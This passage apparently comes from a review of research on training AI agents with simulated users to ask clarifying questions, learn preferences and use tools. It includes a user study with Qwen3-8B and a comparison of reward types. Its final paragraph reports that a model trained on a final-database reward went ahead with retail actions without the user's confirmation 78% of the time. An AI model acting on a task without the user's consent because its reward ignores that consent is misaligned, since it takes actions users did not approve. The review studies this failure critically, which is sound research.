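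Their own study is stronger, with 76 people and a preregistered plan. They removed details from long descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details in the agent's final description. In simulation, the trained agent recovered 78% of the hidden details, up from 28%, with the same number of questions. When the agent couldn't ask questions, training made no difference, so the gain came from better questions, not better guesses.

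The participants, who could stop answering whenever they liked, then used the original and trained versions to recreate a photograph with an image generator.

| Average per round | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |

The trained version got closer to the photograph with fewer but longer questions. Pranav M R and colleagues had thought practice with impatient users might teach the agent to ask the most valuable questions first, but an agent that practised with patient users did slightly better even when the user was impatient. As with the incomplete replies, practice with a more difficult user was not enough on its own to prepare the agent for one.

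Role-play may have worked here and failed in Suh and colleagues' study because the rewards differed. Hidden details are facts, so it matters little whether the simulated user states them politely. In Suh and colleagues' study, the reward was a language model's rating of the whole conversation. Their two assistants also differed most on creative writing and role-playing requests, and not significantly on mathematics or programming, where answers tend to be right or wrong. But the type of reward doesn't explain every result, because Wu and colleagues also trained a writing assistant with role-play, and its users liked it.

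Simulated users would be safer for training a personal assistant to ask about the time of a dinner than about the user's taste in restaurants. A simulated user can give the time from a script as well as a person can, but it may describe its taste far more clearly than a real diner would.

### Questions, preferences and tools together

Sun and colleagues come closest to testing a trained agent on all three demands. Their agent asks questions, adapts to its user and operates tools, which change real files in the repair tasks. But the preferences concern only how the agent should ask questions. A user who insists on multiple-choice questions needs the same repair as one who refuses them, so the agent never has to infer a preference from past behaviour and act on it.

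Qian and colleagues' agents learned both travel preferences and customer-service tools, but in separate tasks. The agent has to work out a user's tastes only in the travel tasks, where it searches and recommends without booking anything. In customer service, it changes orders. After training with equal credit and discounted scores, the 8B model scored 0.57 on travel and completed 18% of the service tasks. Bao and colleagues' agents make bookings from requirements that users supply in conversation, with no history to consult. None of these studies tested a trained agent on a task like the Friday dinner, which requires clarification, personalisation and tool use together.

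Testing skills separately can miss the damage that a reward for one does to another. On the retail tasks, Bao and colleagues' reward checked only the final database. When the sentence containing the user's "yes" was missing, the untrained 4B model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with complete replies, the model had a higher success rate, but it went ahead without the "yes" 78% of the time. An assistant with that habit might book the private room for half past seven before the user had accepted the earlier time.
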